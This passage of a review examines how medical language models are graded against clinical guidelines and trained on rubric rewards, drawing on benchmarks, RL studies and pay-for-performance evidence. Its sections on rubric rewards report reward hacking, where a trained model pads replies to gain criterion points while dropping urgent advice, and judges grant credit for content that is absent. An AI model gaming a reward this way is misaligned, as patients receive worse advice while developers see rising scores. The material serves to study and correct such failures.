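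Search tools helped unevenly. With ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical tools, GPT-5 scored 51.9 per cent on the earlier editions and 85.3 per cent on the current ones. With Biomni, a research agent that runs its own searches, it scored 43.6 per cent on the earlier editions and 76.6 per cent on the current ones, which was lower than its score without tools. In one failed case, about a rare digestive tumour, the system found the right Spanish guideline but still answered wrongly. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to other documents it had retrieved, which may have conflicted with the guideline.

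### Noticing a change and applying all of it

Zeng and colleagues built ChronoEvo, a benchmark that does not require the model to search, from TempoMed's guideline sequences. It contains the 1,709 changes of 12 kinds described earlier. For each change, the model reads the old recommendation, its year and a supporting passage from the new guideline, then writes the updated recommendation.

A judge then decides whether the answer meets each of three criteria. To recognise the change, the answer only has to reflect its main direction. To be clinically correct, it must be consistent with the new recommendation. To fully incorporate the change, it must include every clinically important part, such as which patients the advice covers, the dose and how strongly the panel recommends it.

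An answer can reflect a guideline revision without fully incorporating it. For example, the USPSTF revised its aspirin advice in 2022, and an answer saying that "people in their fifties should now decide with their doctor" reflects the change but leaves out the 10 per cent risk threshold. A healthy woman of 52 might therefore conclude that aspirin was a sensible option for her.

The table shows four of the 14 models, including the strongest and the weakest.

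| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost always noticed what had changed, but more than a fifth of its answers left out something important or got it wrong. Only 8.4 per cent of its answers were clinically incorrect, so at least three-fifths of those flawed answers were still consistent with the new guideline.

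Most of the detailed results are for Qwen3-4B, a small model. It failed to fully incorporate 41.5 per cent of changes but kept outdated advice in only 5.9 per cent of its answers, so it mostly erred by leaving things out. The instruction to give a concise recommendation may have encouraged this, and the model did worse when the new recommendation was long. When Zeng and colleagues instructed it to prioritise the new evidence, it kept outdated advice less often (4.3 per cent), but full incorporation rose only from 58.5 to 59.3 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

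Qwen3-4B kept outdated advice most often when the panel had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7 per cent, compared with 3.0 per cent for newly added recommendations). In a NICE guideline, such a change might replace "offer" with "consider".

The main judge was also a language model, GPT-5, which had extracted and verified the changes. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade all of Qwen3-4B's answers again. The two judges agreed on full incorporation in 88.5 per cent of cases (kappa 0.76), on clinical correctness in 90.0 per cent (0.70) and on recognition in 94.5 per cent (0.57). Kappa is lowest for recognition because nearly every answer passed. But both judges come from OpenAI and could make the same errors.

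As a more independent check, two physicians graded 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They first graded separately, agreeing on full incorporation in 88.0 per cent of cases, and then settled their differences. GPT-5 matched their final verdict in 99.0 per cent of cases on recognition, 89.7 per cent on clinical correctness and 85.3 per cent on full incorporation. It graded 57.3 per cent of the answers as fully incorporating the change, compared with 52.0 per cent for the physicians. If it was equally lenient with GPT-5.6 Sol, that model's true rate would be a few points below 77.9 per cent.

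The physicians judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers to be clinically incorrect, so an incomplete answer from a weaker model is often a real mistake. But the two physicians were an orthopaedic surgeon and a heart surgeon, and they may have missed errors in other fields. They graded the answers against the new recommendation, so their grades show how faithfully the models updated the advice, not whether the new advice was better than the old.

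### When following the guideline doesn't settle the question

In the BMJ experiments, giving a model the wrong edition lowered its score because the model tended to follow whatever text it had. A hospital that wants a model to use its local guideline needs this behaviour, but if the hospital's copy is out of date, the model will give patients outdated advice. The experiments can't show which edition should be followed, because the researchers decided that when they chose the answer key. If they had graded against the older text, supplying it would presumably have raised the scores.

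The case of the 57-year-old man shows how much the label "outdated" can depend on the country. A plan to change only his diet and habits fails under the current American answer key because it follows the superseded threshold. In England the same plan would be up to date, since his blood pressure is below NICE's threshold for hypertension.

Both editions could be reasonable for the woman of 46. Suppose a statin prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes. Among 1,000 women with her risk, 45 would have one within ten years without the drug, and a statin would prevent about 11 of those. The other 989 women would take a daily pill for ten years without that benefit. At NICE's threshold, a ten-year risk of 10 per cent, 25 in 1,000 would benefit. Whether 11 is enough to justify treatment is a value judgement, so a model that gives each country's answer has done what a local doctor would do.

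When guidelines disagree about a fact, as NICE and IQWiG do about graded exercise for ME/CFS, a model that followed each country's guidance perfectly would score 100 per cent in both countries but probably give patients in one of them bad advice.

A newer edition is usually a better reference standard than the one it replaces, because its panel could consider more evidence. A model's higher score against the newer edition isn't further evidence that the edition is better. The changes to the American vaccine schedule in 2026 showed that a later date isn't enough by itself either.

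Local practice isn't always the best standard. In Africa Health Check, a model that recommends a Western drug may be ignoring what is available or acceptable to the patient, but the patient may still be better off with that drug if trials have shown that it cures the illness and nobody has tested the local remedy. Bui and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet separates questions that should have the same answer everywhere from those whose answers can reasonably vary.

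The BMJ regional cases don't fill this gap, because they include only patients for whom the guidelines differ. An evaluator could add patients for whom the guidelines agree, such as a man whose blood pressure stays at 170/100, and deduct marks if the model changes its advice when his location is changed from Texas to Leeds.

Another useful experiment would test how a model responds when there is reason to doubt the supplied text. An evaluator could provide the superseded blood pressure guidance, with its date clearly marked, and ask about the 57-year-old man. The model might follow the text and recommend only diet and exercise, or ignore it and recommend a drug without comment. The most useful reply would probably explain that the supplied guidance advises against a drug but a newer American edition recommends one, so his doctor should check which applies.

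## What happens when guideline-style criteria become a training reward

If a model gives outdated advice because its prompt contains an outdated guideline, replacing the text fixes the problem. Training on an outdated answer key has a longer effect because it changes the model itself, which then gives the old advice even with no guideline in the prompt. The model can also learn lasting behaviors from other faults in the key, such as points for things that don't matter.

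### How a rubric becomes a reward

Most developers who train models on rubrics use a weighted sum, like the one behind HealthBench scores:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

There are *m* criteria. Each *s* is 1 if the judge finds that the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Each *w* is the criterion's point value, which is negative if the criterion describes something to avoid, such as an unsafe dose. A total below 0 counts as 0. A point counts the same whichever criterion it comes from, so a reply can make up for any omission by meeting enough other criteria.

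Most of the runs below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a training algorithm that compares several replies, often eight, to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes replies with a positive result more likely and replies with a negative result less likely. Training can therefore reinforce a poor reply if it scores above the group's average.

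### Who writes the criteria

Most published medical training runs use criteria written by physicians or language models, not criteria linked to guidelines. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model reads a question and a reference answer and writes criteria that it labels essential, important, optional or pitfall. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) retrieves similar cases and has a model write new criteria for the current one. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condenses physicians' criteria from HealthBench into 29 general ones. *FaithMed* (2026) grades each step of a model's reasoning against an evidence-based medicine checklist that a language model refined and a medical expert edited. *Rubricon* (2026) generates rubrics automatically and uses them to train a model on 1,204 HealthBench questions.

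Who writes the criteria matters a good deal. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model four times on the same 5,166 questions, changing only the source of the criteria. The untrained model scored 6.3 on HealthBench-Hard, the hardest part of HealthBench. After training with criteria from a single language model, it scored between 23.6 and 26.0, depending on which model wrote them. It scored 32.7 after training with only the criteria that three models had proposed independently and a fourth had reviewed. The researchers ran each version once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

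Zhu and colleagues point out that if a criterion is wrong, the judge uses it to grade every reply to that question. Requiring three models to agree removes one model's oddities, but not mistakes all three share.

Their results also show why one test score isn't enough. Training on the agreed criteria raised the HealthBench-Hard score but lowered accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, from 76.4 to 64.8 per cent. The score on an instruction-following test fell from 87.3 to 45.3. Later changes to the scoring and the algorithm recovered part of both losses.

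### Training runs that use guideline text

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned guidelines into computer programs. The researchers kept only American documents, because recommendations vary between countries, and used only the newest when several covered the same topic and patients. A language model extracted the recommendations and wrote each one as a decision tree, which the researchers converted into a short program. The program takes details such as a patient's age and test results and returns what the guideline recommends.

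The researchers ran the programs on invented patients to produce questions with known answers. They first trained a model, based on Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate worked answers. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the program's answer, 0 for any other answer, and −1 for a reply in the wrong format. This reward has no list of criteria that a model could satisfy one by one. The table compares the model with other ways of using guidelines, by average score on four tests of medical knowledge and reasoning.

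| How the 9B model used guidelines | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 53.3 |
| Fine-tuning on guidelines | 48.5 |
| Looking guidelines up while answering | 54.1 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards the guideline's steps | 56.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning, on the programs' answers | 58.8 |

The format clearly mattered, since fine-tuning on guidelines made the model worse. But the tests consist of exam questions and real cases, mostly about diagnosis, so they don't measure how often the model follows a guideline. Some of the gain may come from practice in working through a rule's conditions step by step, regardless of its medical content. Training another model on made-up rules of the same form would show how much the medical content contributed.

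Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, reward a model for its reasoning steps as well as its answer. They use multiple-choice questions from *MedGUIDE* (2025), which are based on 55 NCCN decision trees for 17 cancers. The model writes out its steps and then its answer, earning 1 for a right answer plus a bonus for steps that resemble a valid route through the tree. It earns nothing if the answer is wrong, however closely the steps follow the guideline.

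More than one sequence of steps can be valid. For example, NICE and the Brazilian cardiology society reach the same advice about a blood test for heart attacks through different steps. The method therefore compares the model's steps with several candidate sequences. Qwen3-14B trained with this method scored 82.5 for accuracy and 73.5 for adherence, 3.3 and 3.1 points above the best of the other clinical training methods that Bhatt and Zitnik tested.

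The method measures resemblance by counting shared words, which is a crude test of medical reasoning. If two routes each contain 20 distinct words and share 19 of them, they score 19/21, or 0.90, even if the words that differ are "resectable" and "unresectable". Requiring a correct answer reduces this problem, because a route with the wrong word will often lead to the wrong treatment.

Both projects train on the parts of guidelines that have definite answers. Shen and colleagues discarded recommendations they couldn't turn into rules, and *MedGUIDE* left out decision trees with ambiguous endings. The USPSTF's grade C for screening a 78-year-old man is hard to turn into a rule, and a model trained only on definite answers might learn to give a definite answer in his case too.

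Two other projects base part of the reward on guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for matching the American College of Radiology's ratings of which scans are appropriate, and for reasoning that resembles expert examples. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) trains a model for liver cancer with a reward that combines guideline consistency with accuracy, interpretability and clinical evidence.

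These rewards mostly apply to decisions with a known answer. Mutisya and colleagues proposed guideline-based rewards for open-ended replies. The best evidence on how such rewards work comes from rubrics that physicians and language models wrote.

### A higher score and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tests how using the weighted sum as a training reward affects medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions that each had around 30 criteria. They then graded its answers on two measures. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, which resemble those in the reward. Appropriateness is its score on general criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, that HealthBench's physicians had agreed on and the researchers had kept out of training. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro,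 graded the answers on both.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the training and checked the model every 50 steps, most of the fall came in the first 50 steps, when appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8 after 300 steps. A developer who followed only the usual HealthBench score would have thought the training was working.

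The trained model answers the test message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters, several pages of text. The reply fails both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The first requires that any advice to seek emergency care be clear enough not to distract the parent from going. The second requires the reply to ask for the missing facts or explain what to do in each likely situation.

The researchers found the incentive before training the model. They edited its answers to 300 medical questions and recalculated the reward on a 100-point scale. Naming an extra item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3 points, because no criterion forbade it. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as simple rewording changed it. Deleting the main advice and naming one extra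 item could therefore raise the reward by about six points.

They then changed one thing at a time to find the cause. The table shows the main results, averaged over three training runs for each version.

| Version | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
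| Weighted sum, triple weight for critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |

Cutting the replies by 42 per cent barely changed their appropriateness, which suggests that length wasn't the cause of the problem. This doesn't fully rule length out, because the shortened replies were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The grouped versions are better evidence against length as the cause, because their replies were longer than the shortened ones yet more appropriate than them.

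A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model moves away from its original behaviour. Appropriateness stayed low under a weak penalty. A strong penalty restored most of it, but the model then learned little, and its coverage rose by only 1.8 points.

The judge didn't create the reversal either. A judge from the same family as the training judge also scored coverage higher and appropriateness lower after training, although appropriateness fell by 8.2 points rather than 28.1. Two judges then compared pairs of replies without seeing any criteria. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's reply 66 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 94 per cent.

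No clinician graded the trained model's replies. On HealthBench's own check, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other, but Borgohain and Mariathas found that this is a low standard. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size.

Training the model to imitate good answers avoided the problem. The researchers fine-tuned it on a published set of answers, each of which had scored highest of six on its rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about as high as with the best grouped version. A rubric that works badly as a reward can apparently still be used to select good examples. However, the model's accuracy on a medical exam fell from 65.2 to 59.5 per cent.

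### Grouping criteria that belong together

The proposed remedy keeps the criteria but changes how the reward adds them up. Suppose a man has abdominal pain after a car accident, and the answer key gives 5 points for sending him to an emergency department and 1 point for each of ten pieces of advice. Three of the ten are essential, such as not driving himself there, and the other seven are harmless extras, such as resting his neck. Under the grouped reward, the referral and the three essential items form one group worth 8 points, and a reply must include all four to earn any of those points.

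| Reply | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Referral and the three essential items | 8/15 | 8/15 |
| All ten items, no referral | 10/15 | 7/15 |
| Referral and two of the essential items | 7/15 | 0/15 |

The weighted sum gives a higher score to the reply without a hospital referral. Grouping reverses the order, but only by one point. If the key had two more extras, the reply without the referral would win again, 9 to 8. The last row shows another weakness. A reply that includes the referral but omits one essential item gets 0, while one that lists ten tips and no referral gets 7.

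*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a real rubric for a similar patient, with 32 criteria worth 233 points. Eight of these are for stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the patient had already said. A language model sorted the criteria into four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), likely tests (36) and clear communication (20). It also rewrote each group as a short description. Each description ends with a failure clause that cancels the group's points if, for example, the reply presents the situation as not urgent.

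With these changes, coverage reached 35.0 and appropriateness 36.8. That recovers 38 per cent of the lost appropriateness, but the score is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The gap remains because the reward still adds the groups together. Under the real rubric, a reply that failed the emergency group but passed the other three would earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75 per cent.

The grouping may not be essential, because the results were almost the same when the judge read the whole list and gave the reply one overall score. The gain seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

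A stricter option is to give the reply to the man no reward unless it includes the referral, however many extras it lists. Bhatt and Zitnik similarly give no reward unless the answer is correct. This works only if someone knows which decision is essential, and requiring the wrong one would do more harm than giving it a few points.

### Credit for things the reply never said

All these rewards depend on the judge grading replies correctly. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, describe a failure they call vacuous credit, in which the judge marks a criterion as met although the reply omits what the criterion requires. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether this depends on the region. The rubric requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still awards the points.

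To measure the problem, they took 1,000 replies that the training judge had passed and had GPT-5.5 delete the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general statements and kept the required content, the rates were 93.1 and 95.0 per cent, respectively. The judges noticed the missing content only some of the time. If GPT-5.5 sometimes left traces of the required content, the true failure rates are lower.

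False credit can reverse what the model learns. Suppose three replies in a group of four score 0.5 each and the fourth scores 0.6, including 0.2 for a question it doesn't contain. The average is 0.525, so GRPO reinforces the fourth reply. Without the false credit, that reply would score 0.4 against an average of 0.475, and GRPO would discourage it.

When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with these judges, the reward went up while the scores from three stronger judges went down. To fix this, they had the judge give each criterion three scores, for whether the reply satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it, and they used only the lowest. They also revised loosely worded criteria during training, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". These and other changes raised HealthBench-Hard scores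 by 2.5 to 3.2 points over ordinary GRPO, and PubMedQA accuracy by 6 to 20 points.

### What physicians' editing added

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians could improve the criteria. GPT-5.1 drafted rubrics for 7,034 medical questions from real users, and 111 physicians corrected and extended them. The researchers then trained the same 4B model on the drafts and on the edited versions. They also condensed the edited rubrics into 119 general principles, such as conveying possible danger in calm language, and had a model write new rubrics from those principles.

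| Criteria in the reward | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench overall | Safety and ethics (LLMEval-Med) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| Model's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Edited by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Written from the 119 principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

The draft rubrics produced most of the gain. Editing them added 1.7 points on the hard questions and 4.1 overall, but the safety score was 3.6 points lower than with the drafts. Lyu and colleagues say that editing made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the lower safety score doesn't support that claim. Rubrics written from the principles did about as well as the edited ones. Much of the physicians' contribution may therefore have been general advice that a developer can reuse.

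The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost about $15,000. That is roughly five and a half minutes per question, including three physicians' votes on which of two answers was better and at least one round of review by two physicians. This left them little time to look up a guideline. All three voting physicians chose the same answer for 55 per cent of the questions (kappa 0.47).

The HealthBench columns also warrant caution because they measure the kind of coverage that rose in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* while appropriateness fell sharply. Lyu and colleagues did not report results for the physicians' general criteria separately. The rise in safety scores is somewhat reassuring because it comes from a different test.

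### Which of these faults a guideline would cure

Linking criteria to guidelines would help most with invented criteria. No guideline recommends telling a patient that his pain followed the accident he has just described, so a reviewer who had to find a source for that criterion would probably delete it. The accident rubric also fails a reply that doesn't tell the man to avoid eating and drinking. That advice may be sensible if he might need surgery, and a link would let a critic check who recommends it and for which patients. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, filtering out one model's peculiar criteria added seven to nine points, so the benefit of linking could be substantial.

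Taking criteria from guidelines would not fix the problem with a weighted sum. A guideline on injuries may contain dozens of sound recommendations, and a model could still earn points for the minor ones while missing the urgent one. Giving strong recommendations more points might not be enough, because tripling the weight of critical criteria did not improve appropriateness. Strong recommendations would be more useful for choosing which criteria to group or treat as conditions. A developer would still need to check each strong recommendation, since many are based only on a committee's opinion.

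Taking criteria from a guideline also can't make the judge stricter. Tan and colleagues took theirs directly from guidelines, but their judge still passed some vague replies. Using such a judge's scores as a training reward would reinforce vague replies.

Finally, the reward would make a model copy a guideline's mistakes, even if the model gave better advice before training. Suppose a developer in 2020 rewarded agreement with the USPSTF's 2016 advice on aspirin, and the model wrote eight replies to the 55-year-old at raised risk. Seven told him to decide with his doctor, which became the Task Force's advice in 2022, and one told him to start aspirin. The reply recommending aspirin would score 1 and the others 0. That puts it about 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average, so GRPO would strongly reinforce it and discourage the other seven.

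Keeping only the newest edition, as Shen and colleagues do, would not have prevented this, because the Task Force had not yet replaced its advice. A developer could catch such a problem by grading a sample of the trained model's replies against another body's guideline. That second guideline would have to stay out of the reward, or the model would learn to satisfy both.

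## Evidence from patient care on following and departing from guidelines

A grading key taken from one guideline usually covers one illness, but many older patients have four or five. Long before anyone graded language models, doctors had to decide how to treat patients who fell under several guidelines. Some health systems then began to pay doctors according to how often they followed each guideline.

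### One woman and five guidelines

In *Clinical practice guidelines and quality of care for older patients with multiple comorbid diseases* (2005), Boyd, Darer and colleagues described a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoporosis, osteoarthritis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, all moderately severe. They then worked out what she would have to do if her doctor followed a published guideline for each condition.

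She would take 12 drugs in 19 doses at five times of day, costing $406 a month. One of them, a weekly tablet for her bones, only works on an empty stomach, and she has to stay upright for half an hour after taking it. She would also have to follow a diet, do exercises, check her feet and keep a series of appointments.

Parts of this plan conflict. Naproxen would ease her joint pain, but it can raise her blood pressure and, combined with two of her blood pressure drugs, damage her kidneys. Taking it with aspirin makes stomach bleeding more likely, so she needs another drug to protect her stomach. The osteoporosis guideline recommends weight-bearing exercise, but if diabetes had damaged the nerves in her feet, the diabetes guideline would recommend limiting it.

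A grader with five separate answer keys would give this plan full marks. Many doctors would prefer a reply that left out naproxen to protect her kidneys, but that reply would lose points on the arthritis key, even if none of the five keys contained a mistake.

Tinetti, Bogardus and Agostini (2004) had made the general argument a year earlier in *Potential pitfalls of disease-specific guidelines for patients with multiple conditions*. Trials often exclude people with several illnesses, so the evidence may not show what another drug does for someone who already takes many. Patients also differ in what they want. Some may accept daily dizziness for a lower risk of stroke, and others would rather stay steady on their feet. Boyd and colleagues found that most of the nine guidelines they reviewed gave doctors no help with such choices.

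Some newer guidance addresses multimorbidity, meaning two or more long-term conditions at once. In its 2016 guideline on the subject, NICE warns that the evidence behind single-condition guidelines often comes from people without multimorbidity who take fewer drugs. It advises clinicians to ask what matters to the patient and review which treatments she could stop. For example, they should tell someone who has taken a bisphosphonate (a common type of bone drug) for three years that there is no consistent evidence of benefit from taking it for another three.

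If the 79-year-old had already taken her bone tablets for three years, that advice could override a criterion from an osteoporosis guideline. But most of the NICE guideline describes how to review a patient's care rather than which drugs to stop, so it gives a grader few definite answers.

*Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* (Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues, 2015) measured how often such conflicts arise across 12 NICE guidelines. It found 133 potentially serious interactions between drugs recommended in the type 2 diabetes guideline and drugs recommended in the other 11. It also found 32 cases where a drug in the diabetes guideline could seriously harm someone with one of the other conditions, and in 27 of them that condition was chronic kidney disease. An evaluator could therefore catch most of these 32 by checking whether the patient has chronic kidney disease, but would need software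 or a pharmacist to check the 133 pairs of drugs.

The treatment trees that Bergamaschi and colleagues built from BMJ Best Practice address part of this problem because they branch on other illnesses and contraindications. But each case comes from the article on a single condition, so a conflict between two articles would not show up unless one of them mentioned it.

### When health systems grade doctors

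Health systems that use guidelines to measure doctors have to turn each recommendation into something they can count. In *Pitfalls of converting practice guidelines into quality measures*, Walter, Davidowitz and colleagues (2004) examined one such measure, the US Department of Veterans Affairs' count of eligible patients who had been screened for bowel cancer.

The measure recorded whether a patient had the test, but not whether the test made sense for him. A man who refused after a careful discussion counted as a failure, as did a man whose doctor forgot to mention the test. In *Time lag to benefit after screening for breast and colorectal cancer* (2013), Lee, Boscardin and colleagues estimated that about ten years pass before bowel screening prevents one death per 1,000 people. A man with severe heart failure was unlikely to live long enough to benefit, but he counted as a success if he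 had the test, so a clinic could raise its screening rate by giving worse care.

The United Kingdom tried to avoid this fault when it introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) for general practices in 2004. Practices could earn up to 1,050 points a year, worth as much as a quarter of their income. Many of the points depended on the share of patients who received recommended care or reached a target. Doctors could exclude patients from the calculation, a process called exception reporting, if they had ignored three invitations, refused treatment, were terminally ill or very frail, could not tolerate the drug, or were already taking the highest dose they could tolerate.

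Under one early indicator, practices could earn up to 56 points for keeping patients with hypertension at or below 150/90. Points started at zero when 25 per cent of these patients met the target and rose evenly to the maximum at 70 per cent. A practice where 600 of 1,000 such patients met the target would earn about 44 points. If it excluded 100 of the other 400, its rate would rise from 60 to 67 per cent (600 of 900), and it would earn about 52 points without treating anyone differently.

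Most practices seem to have used exclusions sparingly. *Pay-for-Performance Programs in Family Practices in the United Kingdom* (Doran, Fullwood and colleagues, 2006) found that the typical English practice excluded 6 per cent of patients in the scheme's first year. Only 91 of about 8,100 practices excluded more than 15 per cent. Those 91 may have been gaming the scheme or treating unusually frail patients, and the rates alone can't show which. *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2010) did find signs that some Scottish practices used exclusions to reach their targets.

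The evidence that patients lived longer is weaker. In *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care on mortality*, Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues (2016) compared the United Kingdom with similar countries. Deaths from the conditions the scheme covered fell by about four per 100,000 more than expected, a difference that could have been due to chance. In *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England*, Campbell, Reeves and colleagues (2009) found that care for asthma and diabetes improved faster at first, but the improvement soon slowed. Some aspects of care that the scheme did not reward got worse.

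Part of the measured improvement was probably better record-keeping. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) tracked what happened after the scheme stopped paying for 12 indicators in 2014. The share of patients with high blood pressure whose records showed lifestyle advice fell by 62 percentage points within a year. Laboratory testing fell much less. A doctor can record advice by ticking a box, whereas a blood test requires a sample, so the tests are better evidence of what doctors did. The difference between recording care and providing it also matters when grading a language model, because most graders see only the text of its answer.

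### How often a departure is justified

An evaluator who allows exceptions to a guideline needs to know roughly how many departures are justified. *Frequency of inappropriate medical exceptions to quality measures* (Persell, Dolan and colleagues, 2010) reports an audit of a large internal medicine practice in Chicago. When doctors there departed from a recommendation for a medical reason, they could record the reason in the patient's file, and other physicians then reviewed it. The reviewers accepted 94 per cent of 614 such exceptions, rejected 3 per cent and were unsure about the rest.

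The Kenyan trial described earlier produced a very different figure. Agweyu and colleagues tested a tool that read the clinician's notes during each visit and showed a red alert when it detected a serious problem. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged about 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The panel then judged whether the clinician's response was justified.

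| Clinician's response to the alert | Alerts | Response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The panel therefore accepted only 104 of 805 full or partial departures, or 13 per cent. The gap between 13 and 94 per cent depends a lot on which departures the reviewers saw. In Chicago they saw only those that a doctor had chosen to report and explain. In Kenya they saw cases that the tool had already flagged as serious. A clinician there may also have had a good reason that was not recorded, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. Neither figure applies to departures in general, but the comparison is a good argument for asking models to give their reasons.

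Specialists also depart from guidelines fairly often, as the Brandenburg tumour board did in nine of 30 cases. *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, a much larger study from Korea, suggests why. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three older models recommend treatment for 13,614 patients with liver cancer, using prompts that referred to American and European guidelines, and compared the recommendations with what doctors had done.

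Closer agreement between the doctors and the models was associated with longer survival in early disease but shorter survival in advanced disease, according to ecancer. The guidelines recommend drugs that act on the whole body for advanced cancer, but The ASCO Post reports that doctors more often treated the tumour directly if the patient's liver still worked well. They also avoided curative treatments in early disease if the liver was too weak.

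This doesn't prove that departing from the guidelines kept anyone alive, because patients with healthier livers tend to live longer under any treatment, and they were also the ones whose doctors departed from the guidelines. But the doctors' choices followed liver health, which is medically relevant, and an answer key that omitted it would have marked many of those choices wrong.

### Better plans and uncertain outcomes

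The Kenyan trial also tested whether better-rated plans lead to better health. Its tool ran on GPT-4o and was instructed to follow Kenyan national guidelines, and clinicians could accept or ignore its advice. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

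Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 per cent). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23 per cent. The margin of error ranged from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase, so the trial could not rule out that the tool had no effect.

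The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, which is unusual and may be because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician who had the tool, while at another, 585 of 675 saw one who did not. If the first clinic had sicker patients, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it is. The researchers estimate that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which would have been ten fewer per 1,000.

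The evidence that treatment plans improved is statistically much stronger. Six Kenyan family physicians, each with at least ten years' experience, reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and rated their agreement that "the recorded treatment plan was appropriate", from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The odds of a higher rating were 1.71 times as great in the AI group. At that ratio, if half of the plans made without AI had earned at least "agree", about 63 per cent of those made with AI would have done so.

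These ratings are physicians' opinions of what clinicians wrote down. The software let clinicians copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some written plans may have improved more than the care patients received. Specific decisions changed little. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76 per cent in the AI group and 79 per cent in the other. The panel judged the antibiotic decision correct for 42 per cent in the AI group and 46 per cent in the other. Each group had fewer than 200 such patients, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement.

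The tool may also have had little influence on many visits. An earlier evaluation in Kenyan clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, covered 1,469 visits and found no visible effect on the clinician's decisions in 917 of them. In 362 of those 917 visits, the model had given helpful advice that the clinician didn't take, and unused advice can't improve outcomes however well it scores.

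In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes rated the revised plans more highly, but physicians at the clinics who examined and treated the same patients saw little or no improvement. Neither group knew which plans had been revised.

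The physicians at the clinics could notice things that the notes left out, such as how ill a child looked, so their judgment deserves more weight on whether the plan suited the patient. The academics may have been better placed to notice departures from standard care. Like the academics, graders in most language model benchmarks read a written case and a written plan, so even a large gain on such a benchmark might do little for patients.

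### What the extra care would cost

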